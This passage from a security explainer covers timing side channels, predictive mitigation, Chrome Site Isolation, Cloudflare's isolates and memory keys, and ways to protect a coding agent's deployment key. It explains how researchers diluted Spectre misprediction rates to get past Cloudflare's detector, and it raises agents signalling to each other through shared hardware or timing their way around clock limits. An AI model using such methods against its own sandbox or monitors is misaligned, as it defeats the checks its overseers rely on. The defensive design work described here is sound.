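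Suppose the credential broker always answers after exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds. The timing of each answer leaks at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At one answer per second, with several requests in progress at once, leaking the 256-bit key takes at least 128 seconds. At five answers a day, it takes at least 26 days. If the broker always answers after exactly 4 seconds, the timing leaks nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0.

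This limit holds for any attacker, unlike a rate measured for one attack, but only if the answers leave on time. A missing answer counts as a fifth case and raises the limit to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. The limit covers only the timing of the answers. While the broker works, it may still leave traces in a shared cache or delay other customers' requests, as happens on model servers.

A single fixed time has to be long enough for the slowest request. If most requests take 0.1 seconds and a few take 4, everyone waits 4 seconds. That doesn't matter for a release that a person has just approved, but it would make a busy web service unusable.

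### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a compromise in which a program in front of the server predicts when each answer will be ready and holds early answers until then. The program starts with a fast schedule and switches to a slower one if an answer misses its predicted time. An observer learns something from the timing only when an answer is late.

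In a simple version, the first prediction is 0.1 seconds, and each miss doubles it, up to 12.8 seconds. If no request takes longer than that, the prediction can double at most seven times. Over 1,000 answers, the observer learns only when those doublings happened. Each doubling happens at one of the 1,000 answers or never, which gives at most 1,001 possibilities, so the total leak is at most 7 × log₂ 1,001, or about 70 bits. A server that chose freely between the same eight times could leak 3 bits per answer, or 3,000 bits in total.

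The delay can be large. If one request takes 3 seconds, the prediction rises to 3.2 seconds, and every later answer takes that long even if it is ready after 0.1 seconds. The program could later return to a faster schedule, but this would allow more missed predictions and so more leakage.

*Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes how to reduce the delay by basing predictions on any public information. For example, the broker could keep one schedule for releases and another for status checks, since the customer already knows which kind of request they sent. A slow release then doesn't delay later status checks. Each schedule can leak information separately, so the limit on total leakage is the sum of the two schedules' limits.

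### Site isolation in Chrome

Chrome and Cloudflare responded to Spectre in opposite ways. Chrome puts different websites in separate processes, as *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes. A malicious page can still read its own process's memory, but that memory normally no longer contains another site's data.

Google turned on Site Isolation by default for desktop computers in Chrome 67, in 2018. gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission* reports that Chrome used about 20% more memory in initial tests. On Android, Google at first isolated only sites where users enter passwords, according to Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019), presumably because phones have less memory to spare.

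In the conference talk *Site Isolation*, Oskov (2019) pointed out some remaining gaps. Different parts of one site, such as google.com and mail.google.com, could still share a process. Many types of data could still end up in another site's process, and attacks that cross process boundaries needed other defences.

### Many customers in one process at Cloudflare

Cloudflare has to separate many more programs than a browser does, and it starts them when web requests arrive. It runs each program in an isolate, which it says starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. Cloudflare estimates that an isolate starts about 100 times faster than a typical container and uses a tenth to a hundredth of the memory. At 3 MB each, 1,000 isolates would need 3 GB, while 1,000 containers would need 30 to 300 GB.

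These are Cloudflare's own figures for a product it sells, and they compare it with a container, which needs more than an ordinary process and so makes the product look better. Still, the difference explains why Cloudflare didn't copy Chrome. At first it moved only suspicious programs into their own processes, and it added hardware protection after Schwarzl and colleagues got past its detector.

The hardware protection gives each customer's memory one of about 12 protection keys. If keys are assigned at random, the processor blocks about 92% of forbidden reads, because 11 in 12 hit memory with a different key. An attacker can weaken this protection by starting more programs. With 12 programs, each with a random key, the chance that at least one shares a particular victim's key is 1 − (11/12)¹², or about 65%.

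Cloudflare therefore also assigns keys in rotation, so that no two customers within 32 GiB of address space share a key. A separate change to the JavaScript engine replaces full memory addresses with short offsets, which can't reach beyond that distance. Schwarzl and colleagues, some of whom work at Cloudflare, say that together these measures cover all customers. They also warn that some objects in the engine still don't use the offsets, and that other forms of Spectre might bypass these defences.

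*Cloudflare Says Containers Are Too Slow for AI Agent Sandboxing* reports that Cloudflare now offers isolates for code that AI agents write. A developer can keep most of their speed and still separate customers by starting one process per customer and running only that customer's snippets in it. A read that the processor makes after guessing wrong could then expose one snippet's data to another snippet from the same customer, but not to another customer.

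### Protecting the coding agent

The customer should first move the deployment key to a broker on a separate machine. No cache or Spectre attack on the rented machine can then reach the key. The broker's signing code should run in constant time, and every answer should take the same time. Schwarzl and colleagues discuss a similar design for Cloudflare called LeakLess, in which a separate program inserts secrets into outgoing requests. Its weakness is that developers must mark every secret themselves.

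Separating customers by machine helps most with the source files, because they have to stay where the agent works. A dedicated host protects them from other customers even if researchers discover a new processor flaw. If a dedicated host is too expensive, the customer can choose a provider that doesn't share cores between customers and keeps its processors' software up to date. An agent that can read private files and an agent that can browse the web should run on different machines, so that they can't signal to each other through shared hardware.

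The sandbox can withhold the precise clock and limit the agent's connections to the few services it needs, which also removes most outside sources of time. The agent can still estimate time by counting how much work it does before an allowed service answers, so these limits slow an attack but don't replace separate machines.

Monitoring belongs last because it acts after an attack has started, and a key can leak in seconds.

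### What monitoring can show

Ge and colleagues tested for leaks by sending known values and estimating how much the receiver's measurements revealed about them. They then shuffled the measurements 100 times, breaking any real connection to the values sent, and repeated the estimate after each shuffle. If the original estimate was clearly higher than the shuffled ones, the channel leaked. If it wasn't, they had found no evidence of a leak with that method on that machine. As they point out, no amount of sampled data can prove that a leak doesn't exist.

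Watching for attacks by unknown programs is harder. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (Schuster and Gruss, 2021) describes the detector that Cloudflare adopted, which wrongly flagged only 0.61% of programs. But if one program in 100,000 is an attack, the detector raises about 610 false alarms for each attack. Cloudflare could tolerate this because a false alarm only moved a program into its own process. False alarms would be a serious problem if every alarm stopped a customer's agent.

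The 2021 study claimed that this detector gave statistically the same security as separate processes. Schwarzl and colleagues later showed otherwise. The detector flagged programs that caused many wrong guesses by the processor relative to the number of instruction-address lookups. Suppose the threshold is 20 wrong guesses per 1,000 lookups, and an attack causes 50 wrong guesses in 1,000 lookups. If the attacker adds network activity that causes 9,000 more lookups, the rate falls to 5 per 1,000 and the same attack goes unflagged. Cloudflare also moved a flagged program only after it had finished, so the attacker's program, which kept running, was not moved.

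Cloudflare found no sign of real attacks over three years, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because its detector had failed to stop the researchers. An attack that only reads memory and measures time leaves few other traces.

The customer can get clearer evidence by watching for use of the stolen data. The deployment service can report any release that nobody approved. The customer can also leave a false key among the source files and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Such an attempt would prove that the key had leaked, but not whether it leaked through a cache, a package request or a carelessly written log.
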